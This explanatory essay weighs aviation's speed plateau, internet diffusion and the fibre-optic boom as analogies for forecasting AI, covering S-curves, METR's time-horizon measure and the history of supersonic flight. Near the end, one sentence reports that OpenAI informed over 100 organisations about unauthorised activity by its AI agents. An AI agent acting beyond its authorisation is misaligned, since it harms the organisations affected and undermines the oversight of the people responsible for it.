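# Aviation, the internet and the fibre-optic boom as guides to the course of AI

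## How a forecast by historical analogy works

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on a comparison with an earlier technology whose history is known. Comparisons with aviation, the internet and fibre-optic networks are common. Aircraft speeds rose for about half a century and then levelled off, and people who start from aviation usually expect AI models to stop improving too. The internet took decades to change the economy, and people who start there expect firms and public bodies to take up AI slowly, however capable it becomes. Around the turn of the century, telecommunications companies laid fibre-optic networks far ahead of demand, and many of them went bankrupt. People who start from fibre usually forecast heavy losses for whoever is paying for AI data centres.

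All three are arguments by analogy. Philosophers have studied such arguments since Aristotle. Their examples come mostly from the sciences and the law, but their findings about when these arguments succeed also apply to forecasting.

### The form of the argument

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* the argument runs from a familiar source to a less familiar target. For a forecast about AI, the source is a past technology (the *source case*) and the target is AI:

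1. The source case had features A and B, and it had outcome C.
2. AI has features A and B.
3. So AI will probably have outcome C as well.

The fibre-optic boom involved building ahead of demand with borrowed money, and it ended in bankruptcies. A forecast by analogy might add the premise that AI companies are also building ahead of demand with borrowed money, and conclude that bankruptcies will follow there too. That conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. The premises give it some support, but it is difficult to judge how much.

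An analogy can't be judged by counting similarities, because a similarity supports a forecast only if it bears on the outcome being forecast. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on an axis and that several have moons, and he thought it "not unreasonable" that they too have inhabitants. The similarities were real, but nobody knew which of them, if any, had to do with the Earth's having life, and John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected the argument for that reason. Similarly, aviation and AI have both drawn on military research money, but this supports a forecast that AI will level off only if military money helped end the rise in aircraft speeds.

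In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse made argument by analogy precise by setting it out in two columns, one for the source (the past case) and one for the target (the case being forecast). Each row pairs similar features, and causal relations connect the features within a column. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hesse required the known similarities to be causally related, in the source, to the feature being predicted, because the forecaster hopes to find the same relation in the target. She also required that the features essential to that relation not be among the known differences between the two cases.

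An analogy can still fail when its causal account of the past is sound. The philosopher John Norton collects examples in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Living under water is causally connected with having gills, and whales live under water and look much like fish, but they are mammals and have no gills. Sound waves and water waves both travel through a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light waves must also have one, the ether, an idea physics later abandoned. Norton observes that these analogies looked strong at the time. People recognised them as false only after learning more about whales or light, and studying fish or sound more closely would not have helped.

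Some features of AI have no counterpart in the source cases, and any of them might block the inference from those cases to AI. For example, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen argues in *How Big Is AI?* that earlier technologies spread as fast as people learned to use them, whereas AI can teach workers how to use it and can rewrite the procedures it has to fit into. If he is right, one cause of the internet's slow spread is weaker for AI. Other causes may be just as strong, and Nielsen himself expects large companies and government agencies to adapt slowly. So a forecaster who relies on a single source case has to study history to establish what caused the outcome there, and study AI itself to establish whether the same cause applies and whether anything counteracts it.

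One objection to Hesse's condition is that good analogies sometimes work without any known cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and smell. Pointed objects attract the fluid, so he guessed that they would attract lightning too, though he had no theory of why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that a strong correlation can sometimes stand in for causal knowledge. But Franklin could test his guess by experiment, which someone forecasting the AI of 2035 cannot do, and a single source case can't establish a correlation. For that the forecaster needs a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one that the frequency of an outcome among them can serve as an estimate of its probability. If, say, six of twenty comparable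 technologies had stopped improving within ten years, 30 per cent would be a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that AI will do the same, even for someone who could not explain any of the six. The estimate then depends on which technologies count as comparable, and two careful people may draw up different lists.

How much support an analogy needs also depends on what the forecaster claims. A forecaster may use one only to show that a possibility deserves attention, or to argue that an outcome is probable to some degree. A rough resemblance may be enough to support "AI performance could level off, as aircraft speed did". "AI performance will level off before 2030" needs far more support, including a reason to expect similar timing.

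### Performance, diffusion and return

The outcome C is a different quantity in each of the three comparisons.

The aviation comparison concerns *performance*, or how well the technology does its job, measured by an aircraft's speed in kilometres per hour or the difficulty of the tasks an AI model can complete. The internet comparison concerns *diffusion*, the spread of an available technology through people, firms and institutions. Its measures are the share of people and organisations using the technology and, later, changes in how firms work and how much they produce. The fibre comparison concerns *return on investment*, what the owners of cables or data centres earn relative to their capital expenditure (capex), the money they spent on long-lived assets such as cables, chips and buildings.

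Use of a technology can grow while the firms that supply it fail. In the fibre case, internet traffic kept growing while many of the firms that carried it went bankrupt. If traffic doubles in a year and competition cuts the price of carrying each unit by two thirds, revenue falls by a third, while the interest due on the carriers' debt stays the same. An analyst who forecast the growth of traffic perfectly could therefore have lost everything by buying the carriers' shares. It would also have been wrong to take the bankruptcies as evidence that people were losing interest in the internet.

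The use of a technology can also keep growing after its performance stops improving. Nielsen thinks that even if AI never improved beyond the best models of 2026, organisations would go on adapting to those models for years, and the eventual effect might be as large as the internet's. On that view, evidence of a plateau in performance is not evidence against a long rise in use, or the reverse.

Even a writer who sees the danger can easily mix the quantities. Nielsen compares worldwide spending on AI, which he puts at $2.5 trillion for 2026, with $7.7 trillion of online sales and internet advertising in 2025, and concludes that AI is likely to overtake the internet early. He concedes that the two figures measure different things. The internet figure is mostly what people spent on purchases made online, including the price of the goods themselves. The AI figure is spending on AI itself, and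 high spending leads to a good return only if enough revenue follows.

The three affect one another. Investors who lose money may stop paying to train better models, and better models may bring in customers. But each of these links is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Exponential growth, S-curves and plateaus

Much of the argument about AI's future is about the shape of a curve. *Exponential growth* is growth by a constant factor in each equal span of time: a quantity that doubles every year grows exponentially, and so does one that gains 3 per cent every year. A *logistic curve*, or *S-curve*, starts out like exponential growth, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. If x is the present level, K the ceiling and r the initial rate of growth, then growth per unit of time on an S-curve is

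r × x × (1 − x/K).

While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards a stop. The table shows two quantities that both start at 1. One doubles every period, while the other starts at almost the same pace but follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100.

| Period | Exponential growth | S-curve | Gain on the S-curve during the period |
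|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 14.8 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 | 17.1 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 15.7 |
| 9 | 512 | 83.8 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 7.4 |

The *inflection point* is the moment on an S-curve when growth per unit of time is greatest and begins to fall. It comes at half the ceiling, which here means during period 7. Until then, each period brings a larger gain than the one before. The growth factor, however, declines from the start, from nearly 2 in the first period to about 1.75 in the fifth and 1.4 in the seventh. The factor can therefore be falling while the gains are still rising, and people who disagree about whether a technology is slowing down are sometimes looking at different measures.

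A *plateau* is a long period in which a measure of performance does not improve, though improvement sometimes resumes later. The term does not imply a particular cause. Improvement can slow gradually at the top of an S-curve, as in the table, or stop abruptly because of a law or a cost.

How well the S-curve fits depends on which of the three quantities it is meant to describe. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that it suits a share of a population, because a share has a built-in maximum. Even then, the ceiling is hard to estimate. They cite Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has fitted many S-curves and who in 2005 expected the share of people using the internet to level off at around 72 per cent; in the United States it has since passed 90. Performance often has no maximum known in advance, so the forecaster has to argue for a ceiling on other grounds. The S-curve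 does not suit the return on investment, which is a ratio and can turn negative while everything in the table is still rising.

Modis has also had a long dispute with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which Fisher and Severini retell. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology levels off, but holds that a successor then takes over with a steeper S-curve, and that the whole sequence adds up to exponential growth. Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Much of the disagreement depends on which measure is plotted. The speed of propeller aircraft has a different history from the speed of all aircraft, and anyone forecasting a plateau in AI likewise has to specify whether they mean one way of building models or all of them.

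### What METR's time horizon measures

Unlike aircraft speed, the ability of an AI model has no natural unit. The closest measure in current use is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

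METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary one. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve for the probability of success against the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

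probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a human needs, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h the probability is one half. With h at two hours and b at 1, the model would have an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on an eight-hour one. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, in this invented case half an hour. The fitted curve is logistic too, but it describes how success falls with the length of the task, and it has no bearing on whether progress over the years follows an S-curve.

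A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human; the model is typically several times faster on those it completes. Its chance of success varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. For example, METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and a quarter, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and was erratic on the rest. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the project. The tasks are mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they leave out much of what people do at work.

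The original paper found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is exponential growth in the sense defined above. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of two hours might be 52 minutes or more than four and a half hours. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variant he tried. This is as expected, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. He could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might alter the slope.

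Increasing the time horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some bends in a plot of time horizons may come from the scale rather than from changes in the pace of research.

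METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used until autumn 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's newer evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). These include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models did worse on work that calls for judgment than on coding. For instance, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

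The technology writer Ramez Naam takes this point much further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Drawing on data from inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that the real research tasks AI models can handle are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply, and that the gap is widening. He mainly criticises people who treat the time horizon as a measure of work in general, an interpretation that METR itself rejects. The time horizon measures performance on a particular kind of task, so it does not provide a forecast of diffusion or profits.

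## Why aircraft stopped getting faster

The forecast that AI performance will level off draws on the history of aviation. Airliner speeds rose almost sixfold between the 1920s and the late 1950s and have hardly changed since, although engineers soon learned to build much faster aircraft.

### Airliner speeds and speed records

| Airliner | Decade | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Junkers G-24 | 1920s | 170 |
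| Douglas DC-3 | 1930s | 333 |
| Boeing Stratocruiser | 1940s | 480 |
| Boeing 707 | 1950s | nearly 1,000 |
| Boeing 787 | 2010s | about 900 |

These figures come from Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk that uses them to make a prediction about the internet. Other sources differ a little, partly because an airliner has both a fastest and a most economical cruising speed. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Commercial aircrafts* lists the 707 at 897 km/h and the 787 at 902 km/h. Sixty years of development did not make airliners noticeably faster, though it is unclear whether they slowed slightly or stayed at about the same speed.

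The same list contains an earlier plateau. The Lockheed Constellation of 1943 flew at 560 km/h and the Douglas DC-7 of 1953 at 555. Both had propellers, which lose efficiency as the tips of their blades approach the speed of sound. The 707, which entered service in 1958 with jet engines, was over 60 per cent faster. Engineers had got from the G-24 to the Stratocruiser with more powerful piston engines and better airframes, but they needed a new type of engine to make aircraft much faster.

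Speed records kept rising for longer. The economist Saifedean Ammous compiled a series of them, mostly from the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, which certifies such records. The Wright brothers reached 11 km/h in 1903. Pilots passed 161 km/h (100 mph) in 1912, 322 km/h (200 mph) in 1921 and 644 km/h (400 mph) in 1931, and an American test pilot broke the sound barrier in 1947. On 28 July 1976 an SR-71, an American spy plane, reached 3,529.6 km/h. That record still stood when Ammous (2017) described it in *Slowdown* as one of the signs that aviation had stagnated.

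The SR-71's 1976 record is for crewed, air-breathing aircraft, which burn their fuel with oxygen from the atmosphere. Rockets carry their own oxygen. The Bell X-1, which broke the sound barrier, was a crewed rocket plane, as was the X-15, which reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at nearly Mach 10, or ten times the speed of sound. It was also air-breathing, but used a scramjet, an engine in which the air stays supersonic while the fuel burns. The record therefore stopped rising in 1967, 1976 or 2004, depending on the category, and the highest speeds came from different types of engine.

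Ammous observes that passengers could usually fly at a record speed two or three decades after a pilot set it. Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, entered service 28 years after the X-1's flight and cruised at about Mach 2. Since its retirement in 2003, no airline has flown passengers faster than sound.

### Drag and engines

In level flight at constant speed, an aircraft's lift equals its weight, and its engines' thrust equals its drag, the resistance of the air. Some of the drag comes from friction and from pushing air aside. This part grows with the square of the speed, so at a given air density, doubling the speed quadruples it. Another part is a by-product of lift and shrinks as the aircraft speeds up. Jets keep the total down by flying high, where the air is thin, so these two kinds of drag alone would not hold airliners to 900 km/h.

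The speed of sound is a greater obstacle. It is about 1,230 km/h at ground level and 1,060 km/h in the cold air where airliners cruise. Pressure changes travel through the air at this speed, so they run ahead of a slower aircraft and the air starts moving aside before the aircraft arrives. They can't run ahead of a supersonic aircraft, so it compresses the air abruptly into shock waves. Creating shock waves takes energy, which adds a form of resistance called *wave drag*. Because air accelerates as it passes over a wing, shock waves form there before the aircraft itself reaches the speed of sound (Mach 1). Today's fastest airliners cruise at about Mach 0.85, just below the speed at which wave drag rises steeply.

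Swept-back wings delay the rise in drag near the speed of sound, but they must be larger and heavier than straight wings to do the same job. The Boeing 707's wings were swept back 35 degrees, and those of the more recent 777 are swept back 31.6 degrees. Mark Drela, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, points out that a slightly slower aircraft needs less sweep and is therefore lighter and cheaper.

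In MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, Drela gives fuel economy as the main reason airliners have not become faster. Part of the explanation is in the engines. An engine produces thrust by throwing air backwards faster than it came in. The thrust is proportional to the mass of air multiplied by the speed added, while the energy wasted in the wake is proportional to the mass multiplied by the *square* of the speed added. An engine that moves twice as much air and adds half as much speed therefore gives the same thrust and wastes half the energy. High-bypass engines apply this principle by using a very large front fan to send up to 93 per cent of the air around the turbine instead of through it. But a jet of air that leaves only a little faster than the aircraft is flying loses its thrust quickly as the aircraft speeds up, and the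 wide engine adds drag. Drela explains that these engines are most efficient at lower speeds, so manufacturers prefer somewhat slower aircraft.

Supersonic flight requires a different aircraft design. A thin body with narrow wings works best above Mach 1, but such wings give little lift at the low speeds of take-off and landing. Concorde's designers solved this with a slender triangular wing. When tilted steeply, it created vortices above it that added lift. The designers could not be sure it would work until the full-sized aircraft flew.

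Heat was another problem. The designers chose Mach 2 because existing aluminium alloys could withstand the temperatures at that speed, whereas Mach 3 would have required titanium and other new materials. Lockheed's engineers needed 66 flights over a year to raise the speed of the A-12, the secret forerunner of the SR-71, from Mach 2 to Mach 3, and heat destroyed the wiring on its first cruise slightly above Mach 3.

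### Why Concorde used so much fuel

The fuel an aircraft burns per seat and kilometre is proportional to

weight per seat / (lift-to-drag ratio × engine efficiency).

This follows from the balance of forces. Thrust must equal drag, which is the aircraft's weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. Thrust multiplied by distance gives the energy needed, and dividing that by the engine's efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy it turns into useful work, gives the energy the fuel must supply. Speed does not appear in this formula, so flying faster uses more fuel per kilometre only because it changes the weight, the lift-to-drag ratio and the engine's efficiency.

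Payload, meaning passengers and cargo, made up about 6 per cent of Concorde's total weight and 20 per cent of an early Boeing 747's. Concorde therefore weighed nearly 17 tonnes at take-off for every tonne of payload, compared with 5 tonnes for the 747, or 3.3 times as much. Its lift-to-drag ratio at Mach 2 was a little over 7, compared with about 17 for the 747, so it needed about 2.4 times as much thrust for each tonne of total weight. Together, these differences meant that Concorde needed about eight times as much thrust per tonne of payload. Its engines partly offset this, because at Mach 2 they turned a larger share of the fuel's energy into useful work than the 747's did. The result is roughly in line with the common estimate that supersonic travel takes five to seven times as much fuel as subsonic travel.

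On these figures the extra weight matters most, but much of it results from drag. Suppose a subsonic airliner takes off with 20 per cent of its weight in payload, 50 per cent in structure and engines and 30 per cent in fuel, and lands with empty tanks at 70 per cent of its take-off weight. In each kilometre it burns a fixed fraction of its current weight. Halving the lift-to-drag ratio doubles that fraction, so the share of take-off weight left after the same distance is squared, falling from 0.7 to 0.49. The aircraft now needs 51 per cent of its take-off weight in fuel, and with structure and engines still at 50 per cent it can't carry any passengers.

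Concorde's designers saved enough weight elsewhere for it to carry about 100 people, but if its range had been 2 per cent shorter, it could not have crossed the Atlantic.

### Noise, fuel prices and the value of time

The shock waves from a supersonic aircraft reach the ground as a *sonic boom*, which people hear all along its route, not only where it breaks the sound barrier. An American B-58 bomber that set a speed record between Los Angeles and New York smashed windows on the way and drew more than 10,000 complaints. In 1964 the US Air Force flew supersonic aircraft over Oklahoma City for six months to see whether residents would get used to the booms, and 27 per cent said they could not accept regular booms. Earlier tests over St Louis had similar results.

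Meanwhile, the American government had started its own supersonic airliner. President Kennedy announced the programme in June 1963, the day after the airline Pan Am said it had reserved six Concordes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the US, led the project. At the end of 1966 the government selected Boeing's design, the 2707. Its wings swung outwards for take-off and landing and folded back for supersonic flight. The mechanism was heavy, and each attempt to solve one problem created others, until the planned aircraft could not have crossed the Atlantic. In 1968 Boeing replaced the design with a more conventional one.

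By then the project had powerful opponents. The physicist William Shurcliff had founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and environmental groups joined his campaign. Sixteen well-known economists, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, expressed reservations about paying for the aircraft with public money. In late 1969 the Department of Transportation told Boeing to make it 12 decibels quieter, which meant heavier engines and a heavier wing. The 2707 would now weigh 100,000 pounds (45 tonnes) more than a 747, carry two thirds as many passengers and cost twice as much to buy. Boeing said it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production, and Congress cut off the funding in 1971, after the government spent over $800 million. Two years later the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in the US.

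Concorde survived, mainly because the treaty between Britain and France gave neither country a way to withdraw. Airlines had held options on more than 100 aircraft, but almost all of the airlines cancelled. The 1973 oil crisis had raised the price of fuel, which most affected the aircraft that burned the most, while the 747 had made crossing the Atlantic cheaper. A Concorde cost twice as much as a 747 and had about a quarter of the seats, so each seat cost roughly eight times as much. Only 14 entered service, all with the state airlines of Britain and France. British Airways had expected to fly each one for 7.5 hours a day, but averaged 2.6.

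The airlines could fill some of Concorde's seats at very high fares. According to The Independent, some travellers paid 40 times the lowest economy fare to halve their journey time between London and New York. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* reports that a return ticket cost $10,000 to $12,000 shortly before Concorde's retirement. If an economy return cost $1,000 and Concorde saved three hours each way, its passengers were paying at least $1,500 for each hour saved. So few people would pay that much that the airlines made money only on the route between London and New York. Even that profit excluded the cost of developing and buying the aircraft.

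### Did regulation or economics stop the rise?

Boom Supersonic, a company that is developing a new supersonic airliner, blames governments. It says that states built large supersonic airliners before the technology could make them efficient, and designed them more for Cold War rivalry than for airlines' needs. It argues that the US ban then removed the business case for anything better. The company's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* says that supersonic travel should have begun with small business jets, which are easier to make quiet and whose buyers will pay for speed. But business jets fly 75 per cent of their distance over land, where supersonic speed was illegal.

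Ammous goes further and blames state direction of the aircraft industry as a whole. He points out that Concorde attracted more than 100 orders and that the governments refused a private bid for the whole fleet when it retired. He adds that cars have kept getting faster in an industry with more competition and less political control.

The main evidence against both accounts is that private companies also avoided speed where they were free to choose it. Boeing paid for all of the 747's development but resisted paying even a quarter of the cost of the 2707. The orders that Ammous counts were mostly options, and the airlines themselves cancelled them. To explain why scheduled flights take longer now than around 1970, he mentions that pilots are told to fly at Mach 0.78 to 0.82 to save fuel. Many airliners could fly faster, and no law requires airlines to keep to those speeds.

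The timing of the ban does not fit very well either. Subsonic airliners had reached their present speed by 1958, and Congress ended the 2707 two years before the ban took effect. A ban had been possible since the late 1960s, so the prospect may still have put off some buyers. But the ban never applied over the open ocean, and the only airlines that bought Concordes were the two owned by the British and French governments. In the 1990s NASA and the large American manufacturers studied a 300-seat airliner that would have flown faster than sound only over water. They gave it up in 1999 because it could not meet the noise limits they expected at airports and had difficulty matching the cost per seat of ordinary airliners.

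Boom also suspects that the ban was meant to protect American manufacturers from Concorde, since a government worried about noise would have limited noise rather than speed. The FAA said in 1973 that it limited speed because nobody could yet monitor and control sonic booms reliably, and researchers could not agree on an acceptable level. That explains why the rule limited speed, but it does not rule out protectionism.

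The argument about business jets is harder to answer. Their owners care less about fuel than airlines do, and a small market of wealthy buyers might have paid for the improvements that a supersonic airliner needed. Boom says that Dassault, Gulfstream and Cessna all considered supersonic business jets and concluded that they made no sense while the ban lasted. Boom has an interest in that conclusion, but Drela, who has none, also calls the sonic boom "pretty much a show-stopper" for supersonic transport. Costs seem enough to explain why airlines stayed at Mach 0.85. The ban may well explain why nobody developed a smaller and better successor to Concorde, and without one it is hard to know how far costs would have fallen.

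### The ban, the X-59 and Boom in 2025 and 2026

The US government has now begun to lift the ban. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it, with a deadline of early December according to The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency missed the deadline and published a proposal in July 2026. Under FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), an aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over land if the pressure of its boom at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about 5 pascals. Separate rules for take-off and landing noise must follow, and the agency aims to finish both sets by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The House of Representatives passed a bill to the same effect in March 2026. It is awaiting action in the Senate,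 according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026).

One way to meet the limit is *Mach cutoff*, which Boom demonstrated with a small test aircraft in February 2025. Sound travels more slowly in the cold air at altitude than in the warmer air below, which bends the shock waves upwards. If the aircraft is only slightly supersonic, the waves turn back before they reach the ground. In still air this works up to about Mach 1.15, or roughly 1,220 km/h at cruising altitude. That is about a third faster than a 787 but far below Concorde's speed, so lifting the ban would not by itself allow Mach 2 over land.

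NASA is trying to make the boom quieter. Its X-59, a single-seat research aircraft, has a very long nose and a shape that keeps the shock waves from merging into a loud boom. It first flew on 28 October 2025 and first exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026, according to NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026). In September it reached Mach 1.53. The News International's *NASA’s X-59 quiet supersonic jet crosses the US from California to Florida* (2026) reports more than 40 flights by late October and an expected noise on the ground of about 75 decibels. Concorde's booms exceeded 110, according to Nautilus' *NASA’s New Experimental Jet Promises Supersonic Flight Without the Sonic Booms* (2026). The 75 decibels is a design figure, and NASA still has to complete its acoustic measurements. It then plans to fly the X-59 over towns and ask residents what they think of the sound.

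Boom's own airliner, the Overture, is to cruise at Mach 1.7. The large engine makers declined to build an engine for it, so Boom is developing one itself. It first ran the core of a prototype engine in November 2026, at a site in Colorado (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). Kardoudi (2026) counts 130 orders and pre-orders in *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*. Boom's target for the Overture was 2029, but Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United Airlines, said in October that it would take longer. He did not specify which milestone he meant, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

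None of this evidence yet shows whether regulation or economics stopped aircraft from getting faster. The X-59 can show that a quiet supersonic aircraft is possible and that people will tolerate it, but it carries no passengers and so provides no evidence about fares. The orders for the Overture are a little more informative, but airlines once held options on more than 100 Concordes and never bought most of them. Better evidence will come if the ban is lifted and manufacturers can sell supersonic aircraft for routes over land. For example, if business jets then sell well and airliners do not, that would suggest that the ban had held back the business jets but that cost was the obstacle for airliners.

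Even if Overture made a profit, it would be hard to tell whether the repeal of the ban was the main reason. Carbon-fibre composites, better engines and computer simulation have all arrived since the 1970s, and they might matter more. Boom itself estimates that airlines would buy more than 1,000 aircraft of this kind even if the ban stayed in place. If that is right, the ban is no longer what keeps airliners subsonic.

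### What kept improving

While speed stayed level, aircraft became more efficient and gained range. According to AVweb, engines and airframes are a third more efficient than in 1970, which would mean about a quarter less fuel for the same work. Part of the gain came from lighter aircraft. Payload now makes up about 24 per cent of a jetliner's weight, compared with 20 per cent for the early 747. Range with a full load grew from 6,820 km for the 707 to 15,800 km for the Airbus A340-500 of 2003, so passengers on some long routes save the time of a stop even though the aircraft flies no faster.

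The evidence on whether fares have fallen is mixed. Ammous counts cheaper flights among the gains of the past decades, but the AVweb article gives an example of a transatlantic fare that had not fallen. Its writer paid $199 in 1971 for a return flight from New York to Europe, or $1,168 in 2014 dollars, which was a little less than the going price when he wrote. However, his ticket was a discounted youth fare, and a single ticket is weak evidence of what most passengers paid.

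Safety improved the most. Arnold Barnett of MIT has calculated that about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings on commercial flights between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk fell by a factor of almost 40 while airliners got no faster.

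## Whether the causes of the aviation plateau apply to AI

### Stine's forecast of near-infinite speed

By 1961 airliners already flew as fast as they do today. That year the American rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, predicted that people would soon travel almost infinitely fast. He had plotted the top speeds of vehicles since antiquity on one graph, from a horse at 48 km/h through a train at 206 km/h in 1905 to supersonic aircraft and rockets. The top speed of each type of vehicle levelled off, but a new type then overtook it, and speeds rose more steeply.

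The combined curve grew faster than exponentially, and such a curve can reach infinity at a definite date. If a speed takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and so on, it doubles infinitely many times within twenty years. Stine's curve became vertical in 1982, and he worried that this date was too cautious. Later writers often say he forecast travel faster than light, but his phrase was "near-infinite speeds". The fastest crewed flights before 1982, in the Apollo programme, reached just under 40,000 km/h, or about 0.004 per cent of the speed of light.

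The same method had worked before. According to Stine, the US Air Force's research office used a speed curve in 1953 to predict that an unmanned vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957, and Sputnik did so that October. But Stine reported the forecast after it had come true, and it covered only four years, when engineers were already developing the rockets. He had no vehicle in mind for 1982. He admitted he did not know how anyone would reach such speeds, and inferred from the curve alone that a breakthrough must be coming.

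The writer Damien Broderick (1997) objects in *STINE* that Stine had drawn a line through four or five unrelated histories. Broderick adds that a 100-ton ship close to the speed of light would carry the energy of well over 100 million megatons of explosive. Stine's projections allowed for that much energy, because he used another curve to project that every individual would have the energy output of the Sun by 1981.

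Stine expected computers to have as many circuits as the human brain by 1970. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, dismisses his figure of four billion circuits for the brain as guesswork, but credits him with foreseeing the exponential growth of computing power. That growth continued for decades after vehicles had stopped getting faster. Stine had drawn the curves for speed and computing power by the same method, and their shapes did not show which trend would last.

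### Cegłowski's three causes

In a 2014 talk at Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski used the history of aircraft to forecast the future of computing. He imagines a Boeing engineer in 1965 who has seen airliners get faster since he was a boy. The engineer's colleagues are designing an airliner to fly at almost three times the speed of sound, and Pan Am has a waiting list of over 90,000 people for flights to the Moon. The engineer would be very surprised to learn that an airliner in 2014 looks like a 707 and flies no faster.

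Cegłowski gives three causes:

1. Each gain in speed cost more than the one before.
2. Supersonic aircraft did harm that their designers had not considered, including sonic booms and damage to the ozone layer.
3. Existing aircraft were good enough, because few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six.

He thought computing had reached the same point. Intel had abandoned a 7 GHz processor that gave off 150 watts of heat, and customers were moving to phones, which were slower than desktop computers but fitted in a pocket.

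Some of his forecasts have held up. He said that Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor but would not, and the fastest desktop processors still run at about 6 GHz. He also expected the industry to turn away from very high performance because most people did not need it. That was largely true of phones and laptops, but AI companies now fill data centres with the fastest chips they can buy.

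He was wrong about AI itself. He claimed that serious researchers would describe progress in the field as "slow and linear", and his example of the state of the art was a simulated worm with 302 neurons. The time horizon of the leading models has since grown exponentially. He also mocked Elon Musk for warning that something seriously dangerous might happen within ten years at most. The ten years passed without a disaster, but by October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That makes it harder to call such worries fairy tales, as he did.

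His main prediction was that the internet of 2060 would look "recognizably the same" as that of 2014. With 34 years to go, people still read web pages in browsers, though many now ask a chatbot first.

Cegłowski was wrong about high performance because he judged what was good enough by what people did with computers in 2014. Their devices were fast enough for taking pictures, making calls and browsing. Then researchers found that neural networks kept improving with more computing power for training, and no chip was fast enough for that. In aviation, by contrast, nobody after 1958 found a popular use for airliners that required them to fly at Mach 2.

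### Writers who apply the comparison to AI

In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) thinks some parts of Cegłowski's talk have aged better than others, but finds its parable worth considering for language models. His version includes all three causes. He cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that training costs rise roughly fivefold each year, counts energy use among the harms, and doubts that most users need what the newest models add. He suggests developers might do better to shrink models that are already good enough than to build larger ones.

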